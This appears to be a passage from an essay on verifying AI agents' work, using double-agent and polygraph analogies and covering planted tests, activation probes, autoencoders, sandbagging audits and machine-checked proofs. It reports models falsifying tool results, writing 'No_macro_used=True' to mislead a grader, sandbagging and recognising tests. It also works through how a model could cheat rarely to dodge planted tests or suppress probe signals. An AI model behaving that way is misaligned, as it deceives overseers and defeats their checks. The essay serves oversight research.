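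The double agents had to report a good deal of true information to keep the Germans' confidence, so a German officer who tested one of them with a question he could already answer would often have received the right answer. Such questions expose a controlled source only if the service controlling it can't tell which answers the questioner can check.

### The CIA's recruits in Cuba

On June 6, 1987, Major Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, a Cuban intelligence officer, drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and defected to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was a double agent, according to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*. *Castro's Secrets*, Coffey's 2012 review of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, puts the number of double agents at more than four dozen. Cuba had turned some of them after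 the CIA recruited them and had offered others to the CIA as bait.

A defector may also be a controlled source, and one former American counterintelligence expert warned at the time that Aspillaga could be misleading the United States. But Aspillaga supplied names and dates that the CIA could check, and within weeks the Cuban government largely confirmed his story. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a Cuban television series with film of American diplomats leaving marks on benches and picking up bags in the woods. Ten people then told reporters how they had fooled the CIA, and showed radios they said the agency had given them. Cuba had reason to exaggerate, and it could have filmed the diplomats by following them. But the CIA could compare the ten names with its own list of recruits, which Cuban propaganda couldn't alter.

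Cuba ran dozens of double agents, though Latell remarks in MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) that it is hard to keep even one going. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarises an article by Benjamin Fischer, once the CIA's chief historian, who counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union (later Russia). The CIA defended itself by saying that double agents had provided some good intelligence. That was probably true, since Moscow mixed accurate information with false, but a reader who doesn't know that the source is controlled can't tell which is which.

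One of the CIA's tests was the polygraph, which records physiological responses while an examiner asks questions. The evidence that Cuban double agents beat it is suggestive but thin. *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* (2016), a post on a website that campaigns against polygraphs, quotes Scott Carmichael, a retired American counterintelligence officer, who wrote that "agent after agent defeated CIA polygraph examinations". The post names one of them, Nicolas Sirgado. Sullivan (2017), a CIA examiner for three decades, defends the method in *CIA and the Polygraph*. He credits it with exposing a large double-agent operation in Korea in the 1950s and, in 1979, a Czech double agent who had been trained to beat it. He also acknowledges that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while working for Moscow.

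### What passing or failing a test is worth

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why even a fairly accurate test can be poor at finding spies. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. The agency can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
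|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies among those who fail | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive setting, 80% of spies and 16% of innocent employees fail the test, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. But there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, so far more innocent employees than spies fail. A failure raises the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 200. At the strict setting, few innocent people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

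Fienberg (2002) points out in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, his statement as chair of the committee behind the study, that the example also assumes no spy tries to beat the test. Some spies do try, and Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba, reportedly had Cuban training in how to beat polygraphs. She passed one in 1994.

The Council concluded that if agencies use polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed one only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but no more accurate test existed for spies. Overseers of AI agents are better off because, when a monitor flags a run, they can often compare the run with outside records or repeat part of the work.

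A pass is weak evidence of loyalty if most of the people taking the test are disloyal, as the CIA's recruits in Cuba were. Suppose the CIA had 50 Cuban recruits, 48 of them double agents, and gave them all this test at its sensitive setting. About 10 of the double agents would pass, along with one or two of the genuine spies, so roughly 85% of those who passed would still be working for Castro.

Copies of one AI model may be closer to the Cuban case than to the 10,000 employees. Employees differ, so a few can be spies while thousands are loyal. If one copy of a model tends to cheat in some situation, the others probably do too. An overseer therefore learns little by clearing the copies one at a time, and more by finding the situations in which the model cheats.

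### Planted tests for AI agents

A planted test is the AI version of asking a source a question with a known answer. The overseer gives the agent a task whose correct result she already knows, often with a tempting way to cheat, and mixes it in with real work. For example, the programmer could give her agent an invoice bug that she has already fixed and leave the test file open to editing. She can then check the files without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

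Impossible tasks like those Guan and colleagues set can test an AI agent much as Marks's garbled message did a source, because only a dishonest agent reports success. Marks was also suspicious of error-free messages. Long agent runs usually contain failed commands and false starts, so a stretch without any may likewise deserve a closer look.

Planted tests become less useful as models learn to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model was scored on how reliably it rated a test as more test-like than a real session, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Models may notice less when nobody asks them, and the scores are reliable only if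 the models answered honestly.

Some tests are hard to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. For a model that has this information, being given such work is good evidence of a test, however realistic the details are.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned that their alignment was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less. But *A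 Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

These results may not conflict, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and deleting a sentence from its reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the recognition. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written remarks about testing as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

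Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is being graded may behave unusually well, but one that thinks the computers around it are simulated may do things it would avoid if they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that, in a majority of runs, most of the models it tested considered whether internet services were simulated, and often wrote in the same run both that they were real and that they were not. An overseer therefore can't correct for recognition just by assuming that the true rate of misconduct is higher than the measured rate.

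The polygraph example shows how much recognising tests might help a model to cheat. The Council's accuracy index is the same kind of score that Li and colleagues use, and its assumed value of 0.90 is close to the best model's 0.89. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tasks are planted tests and that a model makes errors at the rates in the table's sensitive setting. It recognises 8 of the tests and mistakes 1,598 real tasks for tests. An agency can't treat 1,598 loyal employees as spies, but a model loses little by behaving well on 1,598 real tasks, because it can still cheat on the other 8,392. If it cheats on all of those, it also cheats on the two tests it missed, and the overseer catches it. If it cheats on one in a thousand, it cheats about eight times, with only a 0.2% chance that any of those tasks is a planted test.

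Overseers can respond by building tests from real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues records of real sessions as tests, then has a judge compare the results with other real sessions to check whether the continuations look artificial. The programmer's old invoice bug has a similar advantage because it was once an ordinary task. But such material runs out, and it can't cover dangerous situations that haven't come up yet.

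### Questioning agents separately

Interrogators question suspects separately because people who can't confer have trouble inventing the same details. This check is weaker for copies of one model, which have the same training and tend to answer the same question in the same way, whether or not the answer is true. MI5 and Cuban intelligence had to work to keep their double agents' stories consistent, but copies of a model may give consistent answers without any coordination. If the programmer asks five copies whether the edit to the test file was legitimate, she is in much the same position as a German controller comparing Schmidt's reports with those of MI5's other double agents. Checks that tend to fail together also catch less than their separate detection rates suggest.

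Separate questioning is still useful for details that nobody could guess. Suppose two agents worked on the invoice program and cannot exchange messages. The programmer could ask each which line number appeared in the first error message. If they both give the same unusual number, they probably both saw it. She learns almost nothing if they both say the test passed, because any copy might have said so. A contradiction shows that at least one account is wrong, though the cause may be an ordinary mistake.

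An overseer of an AI agent can also save its state and question it many times from the same point, without it remembering the earlier sessions, which no interrogator could do with a human spy. A spy can keep his story straight by recalling what he said last time, but the restored agent has to produce its story afresh, so a false account that it makes up as it goes along may come out differently each time. Repeated questioning won't expose a falsehood that the model produces reliably.

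### A channel the source does not know about

Britain's decrypts were valuable because the Germans didn't know anyone was reading their messages. The nearest equivalent in the July break-in was the chain of thought, where the agents wrote openly about falsifying their tool calls. A probe of a model's internal activity might offer a similar view, because the model doesn't produce that activity for a reader.

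Such a channel is hard to keep secret from AI models. Models learn from published text, and the July agents had read the paper describing their own test. A developer could stop publishing its monitoring methods, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether the methods work. Using the channel can also reveal it. If Britain had acted too openly on what it read, the Germans might have changed their ciphers or started sending false messages in them. Similarly, a developer that trains a model against everything its hidden monitor finds may teach the model to avoid the monitor.

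A record can also be useful when the agent knows about it, so long as the agent can't change it. The V-1 transmitters would have given Wachtel the right range even if MI5 had known about all of them, provided MI5 couldn't interfere with their signals. A gateway's log of network traffic is the same kind of evidence, so it can stay in use after the agents have read about it, and outsiders can inspect how it works. But the overseer has to be willing to believe the log when it contradicts a source that has often been right.

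## Inspecting a model's internal activity

A gateway's log can show which servers an agent contacted, but not what it was trying to achieve. For evidence of its aims, an overseer can examine the calculations inside the model. These would be harder for an agent to reach than the tool results that the July agents falsified, because the model normally runs on the developer's hardware, outside the agent's sandbox.

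The argument for such white-box methods is that a model has less control over how it produces a text than over the words it writes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, describes a model trained to insert the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. The model denied having a hidden goal, even under hostile questioning, and admitted it only when the questioner gave a password. Interviewing the model without the password would not have revealed the goal, but whatever made it use the word had to be somewhere in its internal activity. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues called white-box methods a promising but immature backstop.

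### How a linear probe works

For each token a language model reads or writes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. They encode what the model has computed so far, such as the topic, the language and the likely next word, but nobody can read that information directly from the numbers.

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a score for one property, such as deception. In an invented example, the activations consist of just two numbers, whereas a real layer has thousands. A researcher builds the probe as follows:

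1. She collects labelled examples. The activations are (1, 2) and (3, 2) for two honest statements, and (2, 5) and (4, 5) for two deceptive ones.
2. She fits a direction. The honest examples average (2, 2) and the deceptive ones (3, 5). Subtracting the first from the second gives (1, 3).
3. She scores each example by multiplying its first number by 1 and its second by 3, then adding the results. The honest statements score 7 and 9, and the deceptive ones 17 and 19.
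4. She sets a threshold. The two groups average 8 and 18, so she chooses 13, halfway between them.
5. She scores new activity. As an agent writes "The invoice test now passes", the activations are (2, 4). The score is 2 + 12 = 14, and the probe flags the message.

If the probe works, it can tell an honest repair from a changed test, although the closing message is the same in both cases.

Researchers usually use a standard statistical method to find the weights that best separate the examples. They set the threshold by checking how often the probe would flag harmless text. A probe also has to combine its scores over many tokens. If one token in a hundred scores 30 and the rest score 8, the average is 8.22, and a probe that uses the average misses the high-scoring token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes performed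 poorly on long prompts, and designed one that picks out the highest-scoring tokens.

### Probes in use

Research by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind helped Google deploy probes in its Gemini models to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. The best probes did about as well as a language model that read the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when the 8% of cases with the least certain probe results were passed to a language model, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

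*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' transcripts, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a separate set. However, an AI judge decided which passages counted as harmful, so the percentages measure agreement with that judge. The probe was also trained on over a million passages labelled in this way, which probably gave it an advantage over the language model.

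In most of these cases, the wrongdoer is the user, and the model has no evident reason to hide anything. Overseers of agents need probes that work when the model itself is misbehaving. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The probes need these later layers because, when misconduct is rare, most of their flags will be false alarms, as with the polygraph.

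### Descriptions in plain English

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic, which trains two extra copies of the model. The verbaliser receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that leaves out something important lowers the score.

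A pair that always guessed the average activation would score 0 on the researchers' scale, and a perfect pair would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Descriptions can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs they degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising, so the researchers now start by training both copies on ordinary English summaries. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

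The descriptions can help explain a false report. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before seeing the tool's result and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how parts of the internal activity contribute to an answer, confirmed that the model had used its earlier calculation.

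In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written this in its reasoning.

Overseers could also use the method to find out when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

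The descriptions are often wrong in their details. One included the quote "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. A reader can check such claims against the text, but has no equivalent reference for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens.

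A deeper objection, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a description may suggest that the model believes it is being tested when the activations might encode only that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of this belief in tests than in real use, and fewer when they made the tests more realistic, but both explanations predict those results.

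Their best reply is an experiment in which they changed the activations. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of its activations to state that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, so the description had captured something the answer depended on. This was a toy setting, and the result did not carry over to the public version of the model. An overseer who wants to know whether a model will behave differently in real use may not need to settle whether an internal state counts as a belief, as long as she can show that behaviour depends on it.

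Activation oracles, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), answer specific questions about activations instead of describing them freely. Asking a specific question is convenient, but it also gives the oracle a hint it can use to make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Small changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle can be unable to detect a particular concept, so the concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

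Long transcripts are also hard to inspect in full, because a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines. Covering every token is impractical when a transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens, and many of the July transcripts ran to millions. The overseer has to choose which tokens to examine, and may choose badly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and found less evidence that the model recognized the test than it had openly written down.

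### Two auditing games

Researchers can test these methods by building a model with a secret and asking other people to find it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. The model had first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that define it, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

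This comparison can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the three successful teams had both. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success at this task depended on the training data. They gave the same kind of model to an AI auditor that had no access to the data. The auditor found the underlying motive 12–15% of the time with descriptions of the model's activations, compared with less than 3% with only other tools. It therefore still failed at least 85% of the time, even with the descriptions. The verbaliser that produced them also gave the auditor some help, because it started as a copy of the target model and had already learned about the invented study. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage.

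*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that AISI ran, in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. A model is sandbagging if it conceals what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of its abilities.

| Model | What the red team had built | Blue team's verdict without training access | Verdict with training access |
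|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitates a much weaker model on many tests unless it sees a password | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking tasks, and overuses double negatives | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Not sandbagging, but overuses double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Not sandbagging, but sometimes switches language | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Not sandbagging; a weak model padded with layers that do nothing | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

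In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified one of five models correctly and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The probes had pointed to Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. But the blue team wasn't sure the probes were measuring deception, so it relied mainly on prompts and transcripts, which misled it.

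The blue team had some reason for doubt. The red team had guessed that double negatives would set off the probes, and they did in both Baobab and Oak. In the two-number example, if a double negative adds 2 to the second number, an honest statement at (3, 2) moves to (3, 4) and scores 15, above the threshold of 13. The blue team could see what caused the false alarms but could not separate them from any real signal. On Oak, the probes did not work at all. The blue team discovered this when it told the model to underperform and the scores did not rise, so it ignored them.

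In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a task and checked whether its performance on similar tasks jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks, where the researchers later measured a gain of about 35 percentage points. But Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on a science test, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it occurred. Overseers must be able to train the model to use this method, but they don't need to interpret its activations.

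The researchers tried ten methods, some only after the game, and found no strong evidence that the later ones would have let the blue team win. The results come from two sandbagging models and one blue team, so they don't give reliable detection rates. The red team had trained the models directly to underperform, without any reasoning about why. A model with a plan of its own might be easier to catch because it might write about the plan, or harder because it might adapt to the investigation.

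*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which an AI investigator audited with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the target, so methods that study behaviour from outside remain competitive. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. The model in the 2025 game had learned partly from invented documents, which may have made its secret easier to find.

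White-box methods work better when the auditor also has an earlier version of the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that describes how a retrained model's activations differ from those of the original. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to conceal one. The method could also identify the aim of the retraining before the retrained model had written anything.

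### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be deception. As *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) explains, the standard training data contain each statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. A probe trained on such pairs might learn to detect when a model is playing a role it was told to play.

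Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement is a lie only if the model believed something else, and the available evidence of what it believed is often another statement by the same model. A probe that depends on such labels therefore has some of the same weakness as the text it was supposed to replace.

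Tests of lie-detecting probes give reason for caution. One well-known probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. *The Geometry of Lies* summarises a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, on which an AI judge that read the transcripts did best overall. Neither the judge nor the ordinary probes could detect lies about what the model itself knew, and only a probe trained on the benchmark's own examples succeeded. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes did not consistently rank actual lying in a game. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines how role-play and accidental patterns in the training data can mislead eight earlier probes.

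Defenders of probes reply that these are problems with the data, and that better data can fix them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, so that no single accidental pattern would separate the examples. It reports that the probes detect sabotage and catch deception that a model doesn't write about. It estimates its labelling error at 0.74%, but this figure is how often the labels disagreed with another AI model, Claude Fable 5, which may share the labellers' mistakes.

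A more promising approach takes the labels from facts that don't depend on what the model reports. *The Geometry of Lies* compares activity on questions whose answers the model knows with activity on questions that nobody can answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers whose native languages are on record, and checks whether descriptions of the model's activity reveal that language. Impossible coding tasks could supply labels for agents, since an agent can pass only by cheating. Such labels are available only for misconduct that leaves a checkable result, so a probe trained on them would still have to generalize to cases like deliberately poor research.

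### Whether a model can disguise its activity

Even a probe with perfect labels would fail if a model could control the activity that the probe reads. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 models to copy a neutral sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as bread. All of them could strengthen the concept in their activations when told to, and nearly all could adjust its strength by degrees. A model with this ability could in principle keep a signal just below a probe's threshold. In the two-number example, moving the activations from (2, 4) to (2, 3) lowers the score from 14 to 11, which is too low to trigger the flag.

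For most of the models, probes with a 1% false-alarm rate caught nearly every case in which the model was thinking about the concept. When models were told not to think about it, the probes caught 5–21% of cases. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles showed the same pattern.

These results are less alarming than they may seem, because copying a sentence doesn't require any thought about bread. Most models could reduce the concept's activity only to the level it has when nobody mentions bread. In such a case, the probe may find nothing because the concept is absent. An agent that plans to falsify a test result, however, has to represent the plan somewhere to carry it out. This resembles the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, but it is stronger because a model can't skip the calculation as it can the writing. The plan might still take a form that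 the probe wasn't trained to detect.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) also found that models have only limited control over their own activations. When the sentence was fixed, only three of ten models could measurably shift their activations. When models could choose their sentences, some shifted their activations considerably, but none did significantly better than expected for a model without special access to its own activity. It is unclear whether this control is increasing. Kowalski and colleagues found that it grew during the training of two models, although the training did not target it. But in most families, newer models scored lower than older ones, and a small model from 2024 scored highest.

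Training a model to evade probes is a greater threat than instructing it to. Kowalski and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to do this by reshaping their activations. In one, a model trained to hide harmless concepts could also evade monitors that were not used in its training. AISI's red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, so the probes' success on Cedar doesn't show that they would still work on a model trained to evade them.

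On present evidence, an agent would find it hard to falsify its internal activity without help, but its developer could make that activity misleading by accident if it rewarded the model for low probe scores, just as scoring written reasoning can teach a model to hide misconduct. In an essay, FAR.AI reports early signs that white-box detectors can withstand this kind of training. It hopes that developers may eventually use them in training, but accepts that the research does not yet support doing so. Until then, developers can keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking.

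### Who can look inside

The programmer in the invoice example can't use any of these methods if the company that provides her agent keeps the weights private, because she sees only the text and the tool calls. With an open-weight model, she could run a probe on her own machine. She could even train a natural language autoencoder, although this took Anthropic's researchers a day and a half on 16 powerful chips for a model with 27 billion parameters. They have released their code and several trained autoencoders for open models.

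Outside evaluators of the leading closed models get only the access that developers allow. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should get activations by default when they suspect that a model is sandbagging or recognizes that it is being tested. It cites Anthropic's own study of Mythos Preview, which found that the model recognized a test without writing so in 6.5% of cases and wrote so in 0.8%. An evaluator with only the text would have seen only the 0.8%. Apollo also argues that training suppresses a signal less easily in activations than in text. This fits the evidence on instructions better than the evidence on models trained to evade probes.

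The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators, where appropriate. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because it evaluates models for the leading companies, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound. Apollo suggests that evaluators could work in isolated environments to protect trade secrets.

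An evaluator who works through a developer's own systems would still rely on the developer to supply the activations. The company could supply activations from a different version of the model, or only from runs it had selected, much as Parmalat gave its auditors a forged bank letter. The evaluator would have better evidence if she could choose the prompts, run them on the weights the company actually uses, and record the activations herself.

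## Checking the work instead of the account of it

A developer can keep outsiders from examining a model's activations, but it has much less power over someone who can test the model's output. When the programmer runs the repaired invoice program on her own invoices, it hardly matters whether the agent that repaired it is honest, because a program that rounds too early gives wrong totals whatever the agent wrote.

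Some checks of this kind settle more than others. The table puts them in rough order, strongest first.

| Check | What it establishes if it succeeds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A statement holds in every case it covers | It may not be the statement people wanted |
| Recomputation | An output follows from the recorded inputs | The inputs may be false |
| Repeating an experiment | The result appears again in a fresh run | Both runs may share a flaw |
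| Inspecting the end state | The system is now as it should be, wherever someone looked | The agent may have done something that left no trace there |

### Checking a result with less work than producing it

Some results are far easier to check than to produce, so checking them need not double the work. One example is the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), the calculation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. If the matrices A and B each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, because each of the 100 million entries in the product needs 10,000.

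Suppose an agent delivers a matrix C and claims that it is A times B. The overseer can use a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977:

1. She flips a coin 10,000 times to get a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. She multiplies C by r.
4. She compares the two answers. If they differ, C is wrong. If they agree, she repeats the test with a new list.

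For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports a product C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), B times r is (6, 8), and A times the result is (22, 50). C times r is (22, 51), so the overseer catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), because the zero cancels the column containing the error. The list (1, 1) also exposes the error and (0, 0) does not, so one trial catches it half the time.

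Each trial misses any wrong product with probability at most 1/2. If an entry is wrong and every coin flip is fixed except the one that multiplies its column, changing that flip from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. The probability that 20 trials all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2^20, just under one in a million. A trial multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each time takes 100 million multiplications of single numbers. Twenty trials take 6 billion, or 0.6% of the trillion needed to multiply the two matrices directly.

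The test works against a dishonest agent only if the agent can't predict r. An agent that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. The overseer should therefore flip the coins after she receives C.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are also much easier to check than to find, if someone writes them in a form a computer can follow. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

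On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, or about 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

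The communities that maintain Lean and its library declared the proof correct the next day. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives their reasons:

- The statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
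- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered. Nobody first had to understand the argument or decide whether to trust Alpöge or Claude.

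A checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. A separately written checker called nanoda had that check, but a week-old version of it also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The false proof was built to get past both checkers. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

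De Moura, who created Lean, fairly says the episode supports using several checkers, since the false proof needed two different bugs. But a forger who knows which checkers the overseer uses can look for a proof that gets past all of them. Lean's developers have since made this harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. If the set theory behind the proof is consistent, this rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the software that compiles and runs it. To reduce that risk, Lean also includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

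So far the danger from agents seems to be mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### What people still have to read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that the statement is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily people can get the statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The Lean version is false because the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0.

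That mistake would be caught, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote an overly weak version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The weak version uses truncated arithmetic, in which subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Under that rule (3 + 3) − 20 is 0, so a careless formula can count 3 and 3 as a solution for 20. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the weakened statement is true. Among the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 and 3 were a correct solution only for 6.

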